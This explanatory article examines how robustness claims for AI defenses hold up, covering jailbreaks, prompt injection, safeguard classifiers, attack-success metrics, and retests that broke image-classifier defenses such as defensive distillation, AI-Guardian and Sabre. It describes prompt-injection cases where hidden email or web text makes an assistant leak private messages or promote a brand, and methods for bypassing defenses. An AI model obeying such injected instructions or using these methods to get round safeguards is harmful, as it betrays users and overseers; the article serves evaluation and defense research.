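# How robustness claims about AI defenses change between publication and deployment

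## What a robustness claim says and how it is tested

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep working as its makers intend while someone tries to make it fail. Research on it centered on image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture, before moving in the 2020s to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Researchers have published defenses for both kinds of system, and companies now run some defenses in public products. When researchers publish a defense, they usually report the share of attacks that got through, which is often close to zero.

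Reported robustness numbers often don't hold up under later testing. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most proposed defenses soon turned out to rest on incorrect or incomplete evaluations. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve language-model defenses, most of which had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success rates. The original numbers may still have been accurate, because a defense can stop every attack its developers tried and fail against one they didn't, so it matters exactly what they claimed.

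### The attacks and the safeguards

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to cause a model to make a mistake. For example, an attacker might shift each pixel in a photograph of a cat by at most 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. A person still sees a cat, but a vulnerable classifier may label it a bus. Formally, the attacker must make the model mislabel the altered picture x′ while keeping D(x, x′), its distance from the original picture x, at or below a small limit ε. Image attacks are easy to score because a tester only has to check whether the change is within the limit and whether the label is wrong.

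Attacks on language models have no such clear boundary. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a bakery's chatbot might be told to keep its recipes secret, but a customer finds an odd way of asking that makes it recite the recipe for lemon cake. If the same way of asking works for every recipe, it is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests.

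Universal jailbreaks worry developers most. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained why in the 2025 threat model for its weapons safeguards. It expected that people seeking a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a single answer would not help them much.

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that a model reads and the model follows them against the user's wishes. For example, a gardening website might carry hidden text telling AI assistants to praise one brand of shears, and an assistant that summarizes the page might do so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives a more serious example, an email whose hidden text gets an assistant to forward the user's private messages to a stranger.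 The attacker can send that email to a thousand inboxes at once.

A developer can train the model itself to resist, and can also add a safeguard classifier, a separate automated check that reads a conversation and blocks or flags harmful content. The bakery's classifier would block any reply containing a recipe. It might also block a harmless reply to a customer who asks whether the cake contains nuts, which is called a false positive.

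### Four parts of a claim

In July 2026, Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier in Claude Fable 5 blocked a particular jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". Read literally, the claim covers only that technique and leaves open how often others would work.

The headline "99% blocked" can describe very different results. The filter may have stopped 99 of 100 prompts from an old public list, or 99 of 100 attempts by experts who had studied it for a month. The figure may also be the share of forbidden requests that went unanswered after one try each, or after a thousand tries each. A filter can block 99% of attacks while blocking half of all legitimate questions. To interpret the figure, a reader needs to know the threat model, the attacks tested, the measure of success, and the defense's side effects on legitimate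 use.

#### The threat model

The threat model is the set of stated limits on what an attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they can use. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defense itself, because without it no experiment could prove the claim wrong. Critics must also stay within these limits to refute the claim. If a defense is claimed to withstand image changes up to a certain size under one measure of distance, an attack that stays small only under a different measure doesn't refute that claim, though it may be useful research.

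The attacker's knowledge is the limit that varies most. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's internals, including its parameters and its gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues further distinguish black-box attackers who see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible output from those who see only the finished text.

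Security researchers generally assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. A defender may keep a replaceable secret, as a cryptographer keeps a key, but should not count on hiding the design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) states that any compelling threat model must at least allow the attacker to know the model's architecture and training algorithm and to send the model queries.

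Academic researchers and companies disagree about whether making an attack take longer counts as robustness. A defense that raises the time needed for an attack from one second to ten adds no robustness by the standard of *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Nasr and colleagues apply the same standard to attacks that take a day on a cluster of graphics chips. Anthropic, by contrast, aimed to put "significant obstacles" in the way of weapon-builders, so a jailbreak that takes months to find is a partial success for the defender. Both standards are reasonable, but a defense can meet the company's and fail the academics', so readers need to know which one a claim uses.

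Changing the threat model can change the result substantially. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded when the attack came directly from the user, compared with an average of 3.77%, about 75 times as high, when the attack was inside emails, web pages or files that the model was handling. The product setting matters as much. According to the technology site VentureBeat, 200 injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards.

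#### The attacks tried

A static evaluation tests a defense against a fixed set of known attacks. It takes little effort to run, and other people can repeat it. Its weakness is that the attacks have only been shown to work against other systems, usually older ones. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defense it targets.

The difference first became clear with image classifiers, in a failure called gradient masking. Many attack algorithms find a misleading picture by following the model's gradients. A defense can hide the gradients, deliberately or by accident, and the algorithm then fails even though misleading pictures still exist. An attacker who knows about the defense can recover the hidden information, for instance by sending many queries and watching how the labels change. Carlini and colleagues concluded that tests without adaptive attacks are "of very limited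 utility".

The two kinds of test gave very different results for Claude Fable 5.1, a current system. On a benchmark of 1,804 prompt injections collected from public competitions, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded in 0.3% of coding cases. Anthropic also reported that Shade, an automated adaptive attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan, succeeded on 9.26% of its attempts in coding tasks, and at least once in 31 of 40 scenarios.

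The gap can't be attributed to adaptiveness alone, because Shade had 200 tries per scenario instead of 15, and Gray Swan had trained it on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. A cybersecurity classifier had also diverted 95% of the answered requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The figure therefore describes the system that users get, and is much weaker evidence about the newest model in it.

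#### The measure of success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of target requests on which at least one attempt works. The two are easy to confuse but can differ widely. In a single experiment, Shade's attack success rate was 9.26% by attempt and 78% by scenario (31 of 40).

A person or, more often, a program must also decide whether an attack succeeded. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight jailbreak methods against three small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and scored the responses in several ways. One attack, which relied on languages with little written material, succeeded in 96.0% of cases under a keyword check that counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but in only 2.7% when a language model judged whether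 the response was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the responses, selected from one of the models, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

No judge in the study was consistently the strictest. Another attack scored zero with a trained classifier and 37.3% with the language-model judge. The stricter judge is not necessarily correct, and the study did not have the independent labels for each response needed to determine which judge was right.

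Even a judge with a known accuracy can mislead. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula. Let a be the true success rate, T the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and F the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

T × a + F × (1 − a).

In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge correctly labels 90% of real successes on one system but counts 30% of failures as successes, the measured success rate is 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% on the other system, the measured rate is 46%, so two equally vulnerable systems appear 14 points apart. A defender can also benefit from the judge unintentionally. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting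 Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that a defense which filters its outputs with the same model that later grades them will score perfectly by construction.

Claims about universal jailbreaks need their own measure. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested Anthropic's safeguard classifiers by giving attackers ten forbidden questions and having a language model grade the answers they obtained against a rubric for detail. To succeed, an attacker had to get sufficiently detailed answers to all ten questions with one technique. An attacker who got only nine had found a weakness, but it did not count as a universal jailbreak.

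#### The cost

A model that refuses everything is perfectly safe and of no use, as Rando and colleagues note, so a success rate means little unless the reader also knows the defense's drawbacks. A defense may make an image classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures, while the drawbacks for a chatbot are mostly that the defense blocks harmless requests and requires more computation. The prototype of Anthropic's classifiers withstood the ten-question test, but Anthropic acknowledged that it refused too many harmless questions and took a lot of computing power to run.

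Developers can deliberately trade a higher false-positive rate for a higher blocking rate. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic described a "safety margin" of probably harmless cybersecurity requests that its classifiers block so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The company made this margin wider than for its earlier models. A better blocking rate can therefore come from a more accurate classifier or just from a more cautious setting, and only the false-positive rate helps to tell which.

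### What repeated attempts do to a percentage

Suppose a defense blocks 99% of attempts, so that each one succeeds with probability p = 0.01, and suppose the attempts are independent. The chance that all K attempts fail is (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If a defense blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker with no limit on tries could make that many in an afternoon.

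Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can give values that are too high. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's measurements for an Anthropic model that newer models have since replaced. The table compares these measurements with the values expected if attempts were independent.

| Attempts | Independent, 1% each | Independent, 4.7% each | Claude Opus 4.5, measured |
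|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

One likely reason for the shortfall is that targets differ in difficulty. If a model complies with each of 100 forbidden requests 1% of the time, 100 tries at each will succeed on about 63 of them. If it always complies with one request and never with the other 99, the first-try rate is again 1%, but 100 tries at each will succeed on only one. The single-try average is the same in both cases, so a developer has to measure success over repeated attempts rather than calculate it from that average. VentureBeat's mid-2026 comparison of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta found that only Anthropic showed how success grows with the number of attempts.

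Repeated attempts have also distorted comparisons between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison that reported success on 89% of target requests for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The first method was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request, while the second got only one response. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. Repetition can work even without a jailbreak technique. When Nguyen and colleagues put unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2, an old Meta model, 100 times each, at least one attempt succeeded for half of the requests, according to their stricter judge.

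The number of attempts a real attacker gets depends on the threat model. Anthropic argues that 200 attempts per scenario is generous, since repeated attempts raise the risk of detection. That argument is fair for a monitored service but much weaker for a model that people can download and attack in private. A long run of failed attacks is also limited evidence of robustness. After about 6,000 injection attempts failed in one public challenge, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) still advised against deploying a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because he saw no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker.

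### From first claim to deployed claim

The first claim that a defense is robust normally appears in a paper or a company announcement. Its authors choose the threat model, the attacks and the measure, and they hope the defense works. Carlini and colleagues ask them to try as hard as they can to break their own defense at this stage.

Outsiders may then test the defense through a rival paper, a public contest, or red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system with permission. If the defense fails, its authors can narrow the claim, publish new results, or say nothing and leave the old number in circulation. Testers sometimes have to correct their own results too. Gray Swan found that it had mislabeled some runs in its evaluations for earlier Claude system cards, and Anthropic published the correction in September 2026.

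A company adopts a defense by building it into a product, often in altered form and alongside other safeguards. Engineers call this combination defense in depth, and it is meant to force an attacker to defeat every layer. The company then makes a deployed claim, which is about the whole running system and may have little to do with the number in the original paper. Outsiders find this claim hard to check because, as Rando and colleagues observe, companies update their models without announcing it, so a tester may not know which version gave the result.

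Many defenses skip some of these stages. A paper can be cited for years without anyone outside testing its defense or anyone using it, and a company can deploy a safeguard that no paper ever described. Other defenses go through the stages more than once, because after a new jailbreak the company repairs the deployed system with a new classifier and reports a new percentage, such as the "over 99%" for Claude Fable 5.

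## Image-classifier defenses, 2016 to 2020

Most of the image-classifier defenses that researchers retested between 2016 and 2020 failed, usually because the original tests had used weak attacks. Adversarial training held up best, and researchers had claimed much less for it than for rival defenses.

Researchers tested these defenses mainly on three public image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains tiny color photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 categories. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under attack. On CIFAR-10, an attack can usually change each pixel value by at most ε = 8/255, or about 0.031 on a 0-to-1 scale.

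### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed training a classifier on softened labels. An ordinary training label assigns a picture entirely to one class, such as the digit 7. A softened label might assign 60% to 7 and 40% to 1 because the digit is badly written and resembles both. The researchers expected a classifier trained this way to fit individual pictures less tightly and therefore react less to small changes in them.

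The softening takes place in the softmax, the last step of the network, which turns raw scores (logits) into probabilities. If the logits are z_1 to z_N, the probability of label i is

F_i = e^(z_i/T) / (e^(z_1/T) + … + e^(z_N/T)).

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising T pushes the probabilities closer together. On CIFAR-10, the highest of the ten probabilities averaged 0.72 at T = 1 and 0.11 at T = 40.

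Defensive distillation trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses its probabilities as new labels for the training pictures. It then trains a second network of the same design on those labels at the same temperature. After training, the temperature goes back to 1.

Papernot and McDaniel's team tested the defense with an attack from their own earlier work, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. They took 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tried to make the classifier give each image each of the nine wrong labels, for 900 attempts per dataset. The defense cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Gradients also shrank by a factor of up to 10^30, which the team took as a sign that the classifier had become less sensitive to changes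 in its input.

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner rebuilt defensive distillation for MNIST and adjusted an existing attack to suit it (*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*). The adjusted attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% of images against an unprotected network, so distillation had not made the network harder to attack.

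That same month, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defense also resisted the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step along the gradient. In August, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three stronger attacks, one for each common way of measuring the size of a change to an image. All three succeeded every time against distilled networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The fast gradient sign method still failed, as the July paper had reported, even after Carlini and Wagner corrected for the vanishing gradients, and they couldn't explain why.

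#### Why the gradients vanished and the weakness remained

During training, the softmax divides every logit by the temperature T. To reach the same probabilities, the network learns to produce logits about T times larger. At T = 100, Carlini and Wagner found that the average total size of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the temperature returns to 1, the softmax no longer scales these logits down.

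The effect is easiest to see with only two labels. Let m = z_1 − z_2 be the lead of label 1 over label 2. At T = 1 the probability of label 1 is F = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and its gradient with respect to the picture x is

∂F/∂x = F(1 − F) × ∂m/∂x.

If the lead m is 5, the factor F(1 − F) is about 0.0066, which is large enough for an attack algorithm to use. If distillation makes every lead 100 times larger, m becomes 500 and the factor falls to about 10^(−217). The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 10^(−45), so the computer stores the factor as zero. The other factor, ∂m/∂x, also becomes 100 times larger, but the product of the two is still zero.

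The classifier's decision changes where m = 0. Multiplying m by 100 doesn't move that point, so the nearest adversarial image is as close as before, but an algorithm that follows the gradient of F can no longer find it.

A real distilled network is a new network, not an exact rescaling of the old one, so the distances shift a little. By one measure, the average change Carlini and Wagner needed to fool the network grew from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. In the original tests, raising the temperature had seemed to make the network steadily safer. But when Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100, the temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the size of the change needed.

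The original paper's derivation that gradients shrink as T rises assumed fixed logits, but training doesn't keep them fixed. Papernot and colleagues also acknowledged that they had only an intuition for why the protection should persist when T returns to 1. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes the original defense as an example of gradient masking and reports that they later extended the method to deal with the numerical problems.

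### Gradient masking at ICLR 2018

After 2016 it became standard to test defenses against strong attacks that refine an image over many steps, and some new defenses seemed to survive even these. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine defenses relied on gradient masking. The researchers bypassed six of these seven completely and one partially, each within the threat model its developers had chosen.

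Some of the seven defenses included a step such as rounding, which has no useful gradient. Others changed each picture at random, so a gradient computed for one random change was misleading for the next. Two passed the picture through such a long series of calculations that the gradient could become too small or too large to use. An approximate gradient was enough for attacks to succeed, although the defenses' developers had assumed that attacks would need an exact one.

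The table shows results for four of the defenses, one of them with and without adversarial training (training on attacked images). The rows use different image collections and attack limits, so only the two accuracy figures within a row are comparable.

| Defense | Pictures | What hid the gradient | Reported robust accuracy | Retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Rounding | 50% | 0% |
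| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Rounding | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations | ImageNet | Non-smooth steps, randomness | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Long series of calculations | 46% | 9% |

The developers of random resizing considered a stronger attack that would account for more of the random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later ran an attack of that kind, which reduced the defense's accuracy to zero.

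Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, much as a thermometer fills up to a mark. In its developers' own tests, a white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples made on a different model, without any access to the defended one, lowered it to 67%. An attacker who knows more should not do worse, so these results suggested that something was wrong.

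*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists this among five warning signs of gradient masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack that takes many steps, which suggests that the longer attack is getting stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures, even though it could replace the whole picture.
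- Random guessing near a picture finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

Any of these signs suggests that the attack is broken and gives little evidence of how strong the defense is. A defense that shows none of them may still be weak, since the list doesn't cover every case of masking.

### Thirteen defenses retested in 2020

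Researchers soon began testing defenses with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) put the share of defenses tested this way at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined whether the better-tested defenses were robust. They chose thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, to cover a range of ideas. Twelve protected image classifiers and one protected speech recognition. Three of the papers had no adaptive test, but most of the others did.

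The team circumvented all thirteen. Developers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

The defenses described as "circumvented" lost very different amounts of accuracy. Several fell to almost zero. Another, which blends each picture with random others before classifying it, fell from about 57% to 43.9%, roughly the underlying model's accuracy without blending. The goal of the attacks was to show that the original tests had overstated robustness, which doesn't require reducing accuracy to zero.

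#### k-Winners-Take-All

The k-Winners-Take-All defense keeps only the largest numbers that each layer of a neural network produces, for example the top tenth, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which numbers are kept, so the output changes abruptly. The developers designed the defense this way to make the gradients useless to attackers. They reported 13.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary network with the defense and 50.0% for one that also had adversarial training.

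The developers had tested gradient-based attacks of 20 to 40 steps, without repeating them. They had also tried adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks trained from different starting points can differ greatly internally, and an adversarial example made for one often fails on the other. The developers hadn't tried attacks that query the defended network itself and observe its outputs.

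An attacker can estimate the output's average slope over a small neighborhood, even though the output jumps from point to point. The defense assumed that an attacker who couldn't use the gradient at a single point had nothing better to use. An attack based on this average slope reduced accuracy to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The same kind of network keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding the defense removed nearly all of the protection that adversarial training provides.

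#### Error-correcting codes

Error-correcting codes allow a message to be recovered when a few of its bits flip. One of the thirteen defenses applied this idea to classifiers by training several networks, each to make a different yes-or-no distinction between images, and giving every label its own pattern of outputs. If an attacker changed the outputs of one or two networks, the rest would still point to the right label. Its developers reported 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031.

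The developers also reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, which should have been impossible. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture into a plain gray square. A classifier has to give identical gray squares the same label, so with ten equally common labels it is right about 10% of the time. Yet they presented the graph containing this result as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as ε grew.

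The cause was the code that combined the networks' outputs, which chained together exponentials and logarithms that largely cancel out mathematically but produce unreliable gradients in computer arithmetic. After Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary operations and used a more stable objective, accuracy fell below 20%. Routine improvements to the attack, such as repeating it from several starting points, reduced accuracy to below 5%. Defensive distillation had also seemed strong four years earlier partly because of a numerical problem in the softmax.

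#### A careful test with the wrong goal

Another defense worried the team more, because its developers "seemed to have done everything right". It used one detector for each label and rejected a picture if the detector for the predicted label found it suspicious. The developers had tested it with an adaptive attack designed for this system. But that attack was designed to fool the detectors for all the wrong labels, when an attacker needs to fool only the detector for the label the classifier predicts. This wasted much of the change the attack was allowed to make to the picture. An attack aimed at only the relevant detector cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, at a setting where the defense wrongly rejected 5% of ordinary pictures.

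These failures have little in common technically. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automatic tool can replace an attack designed by hand for each defense, and they warned against copying even their own attacks. For any fixed attack, someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it. An adaptive attack borrowed from an earlier paper is therefore close to a static evaluation when used on a new defense.

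### Adversarial training

Researchers had trained classifiers on adversarial examples before 2017, often using one-step attacks. The resulting classifiers could learn to recognize those particular examples and remain vulnerable to stronger ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began by stating exactly what a robust classifier should achieve. Its parameters θ should solve

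min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The set S contains every change δ that the attacker may make. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the allowed change that increases the loss most. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average, where E denotes the average.

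The threat model limits the attacker to changes in the set S. For CIFAR-10, S contains every change within the usual limit of 8/255, and the attacker has white-box access. The claim doesn't cover rotated pictures, stickers on objects, or large changes to a few pixels. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* notes that training against attacks bounded by one measure of distance gives only limited protection under others.

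Solving the inner problem exactly would give a guarantee, but nobody can do that for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps in the direction that increases the loss and returns to the allowed range whenever it steps outside. To check whether this came close to the worst case, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at different adversarial examples with very similar losses. This suggests that gradient-based attacks won't find anything much worse, but it doesn't prove that nothing worse exists.

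During training, the method attacks each picture and then adjusts the network to label the attacked version correctly. On CIFAR-10, this network reached 87.3% accuracy on ordinary pictures, compared with 95.2% for the same network trained normally. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% under the strongest attack the researchers tried. They called the robustness significant "but still far from satisfactory" and published the model with an open challenge to break it.

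In their 2018 retest, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner measured 47% accuracy under attack and could not disprove the claim for adversarial training. The claim lasted partly because it was modest, allowing that an attacker could make the network misclassify more than half of the images. It also lasted because the network's gradients stay usable, so standard attacks work properly and give meaningful results. Adding a second defense can make the gradients less usable. With thermometer encoding, for example, the attack used in training was too weak to find the most damaging changes to the images, so the network never learned to resist them.

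### AutoAttack and RobustBench

When each team chose its own attacks and settings, a defense with a reported robust accuracy of 50% could be weaker than one with 45%. In 2020, Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks with no settings for developers to choose. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on fixed image datasets with fixed limits on the attacker.

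In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models across the leaderboard's four tracks. The largest track, CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, had 98 models, which averaged 53.44% robust accuracy.

The leaderboard is most useful for comparing models trained in similar ways. AutoAttack can still miss weaknesses that an adaptive attack would find. It had been run on four of the thirteen defenses from the 2020 retest, and on two of those four it succeeded only partially, while Tramèr and colleagues succeeded completely. It also can't be applied directly to many defenses that detect and reject suspicious pictures. A score on RobustBench is an upper limit on robustness within the stated threat model, because a better attack can only lower it.

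### Certified defenses

A certified defense comes with a proof that no change to an image within a stated limit can alter the classifier's answer. This proof gives a lower bound on robustness, whereas a successful attack gives an upper bound.

Randomized smoothing is a widely used method of this kind. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. Then the winning label cannot change as long as the attacker's change has a total length below

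R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The length is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The proof works because a short shift of the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change the outcome for only a limited share of them. It makes no assumptions about the attacker's method or computing power, and gradient masking cannot affect it.

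With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 limit, gives a total length of about 1.74. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it doesn't cover every attack within that limit.

The guarantee also covers only whether the label will stay the same, so a certified label can still be incorrect. In practice a developer estimates p from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate itself has a small chance of being wrong. Classifying thousands of copies of each picture is also slow.

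Certified defenses have also faced attacks. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which makes changes that exceed the certified limit but still look natural to a person. The classifier can therefore give a wrong answer with a certificate attached, even though the proof remains valid.

### Costs and adoption

Adversarial training makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared robust models with normally trained models of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, where the attacker's limit is only 4/255. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the average gap was 17.5 points, or 14.0 when Bunzel compared only models of the same design. Papers on robust models rarely report this comparison,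 so the loss is easy to miss. Bunzel suggests that a company might accept a 2-point loss as a kind of insurance, but that a 10-point loss could make the model unusable.

Training is also slower. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran seven attack steps on each picture before each network update. Every step needs a gradient calculation, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. Robust classifiers also need larger networks. When the team trained small ones against strong attacks, some gave every picture the same label.

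It is unclear how many deployed vision systems use adversarial training or certified defenses. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they did not believe any deployed system relied on the thirteen defenses they had broken. This limited the harm from those failures, but also means conference acceptance had not led to known use. An operator who expects few attacks has a clear reason to avoid adversarial training, because it lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

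Robust accuracy has improved considerably since 2017. *Auto-ART* (2026), a study of automated robustness testing, gives 70.69% as the state of the art on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit, but Bunzel's July 2026 analysis lists a higher RobustBench result, 75.28%, for the model MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16. No model in that track is more recent than 2024. MeanSparse labels 93.6% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best classifier without a defense. Under attack, it mislabels about one picture in four, even though the task has only ten possible labels.

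## Three defenses broken after publication, and how the record was corrected

Adversarial training is slow and makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures, so researchers have kept looking for a defense without these drawbacks. AI-Guardian, Sabre and Ensemble everything everywhere, published in 2023 and 2024, seemed to offer one. Outside researchers broke all three within months. Published accounts of the breaks mention no correction by the venues that accepted the papers.

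### AI-Guardian

Zhu, Zhang and Chen presented AI-Guardian in 2023 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), a leading computer-security conference. The defense relies on a secret pattern. During training, the classifier learns to label ordinary pictures correctly but to give a scrambled label to any picture that contains the pattern. For example, it might label a plain 7 as "7" and a 7 with the pattern as "2". When a user submits a picture of a 7, the operator's server adds the pattern, gets the answer "2" and translates it back to "7". The defended classifier is

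g(x) = P⁻¹(f(t(x))),

where t adds the secret pattern, f is the trained classifier and P⁻¹ undoes the scrambling.

Under the threat model, an attacker can study f in full, send pictures to g and see the score g gives each label. The attacker does not know the pattern or the scrambling rule, so an adversarial example made against f alone should fail against g. The developers claimed 98% robustness and argued that attackers would "need to hack the server" to learn the pattern.

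In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) showed that an attacker could work out the secret from the system's answers. Carlini trained 100 models with different secrets and recovered every part of the secret each time. For the small images in MNIST, this takes about 785 queries to the defended system. An attacker who knows the secret can attack g directly, which reduced robustness from 98% to 8%. On the developers' released models, the attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong label 92% of the time and reduced accuracy to zero. GPT-4 wrote all the attack code under Carlini's direction, though Carlini believed that writing it by hand would have been faster.

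Keeping a secret key is legitimate, and attackers without it had failed in the developers' tests. But a key is useful only if attackers can't work it out by using the system, and the developers had not tested whether they could. They had also never defined the set of possible patterns, so nobody could calculate how hard the key would be to guess.

The paper's results contained warning signs. Attacks reportedly succeeded less than 15% of the time even when the attacker could replace the central 90% of a picture, where almost all of a handwritten digit lies. Their reported success rate was also below 30% when the attacker could change each pixel by 2.0 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A change of 1.0 is enough to turn any picture into any other, so a working attack would have succeeded every time.

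The developers cooperated with the retest by giving Carlini their source code and commenting on a draft, and they acknowledged that the attack fools their defense. Ten months later, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) cited the defense's paper as an example of impossible claims and mentioned no retraction or correction.

### Sabre

That essay was mainly about *Sabre*, which IEEE S&P accepted the following year. *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed cleaning up an input before classifying it. The defense filters the input by frequency, which can separate fine-grained noise from broad shapes, and a neural network then reconstructs the input from what is left.

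Carlini found two results in the paper that could not be right. One was that Sabre was more than 60% accurate on MNIST even when an attacker could change every pixel by 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. Such an attacker can turn every image into the same gray square, so no classifier can exceed about 10%. The 2020 retest had found the same problem in the defense based on error-correcting codes.

In the other result, Sabre was 83% accurate on ordinary pictures and 94% accurate under attack. The developers replied that Sabre removes noise from its inputs, which makes them easier to classify. But an attacker can always leave a picture unchanged, which would have kept accuracy at 83%, so the attack in the paper was less effective than no attack.

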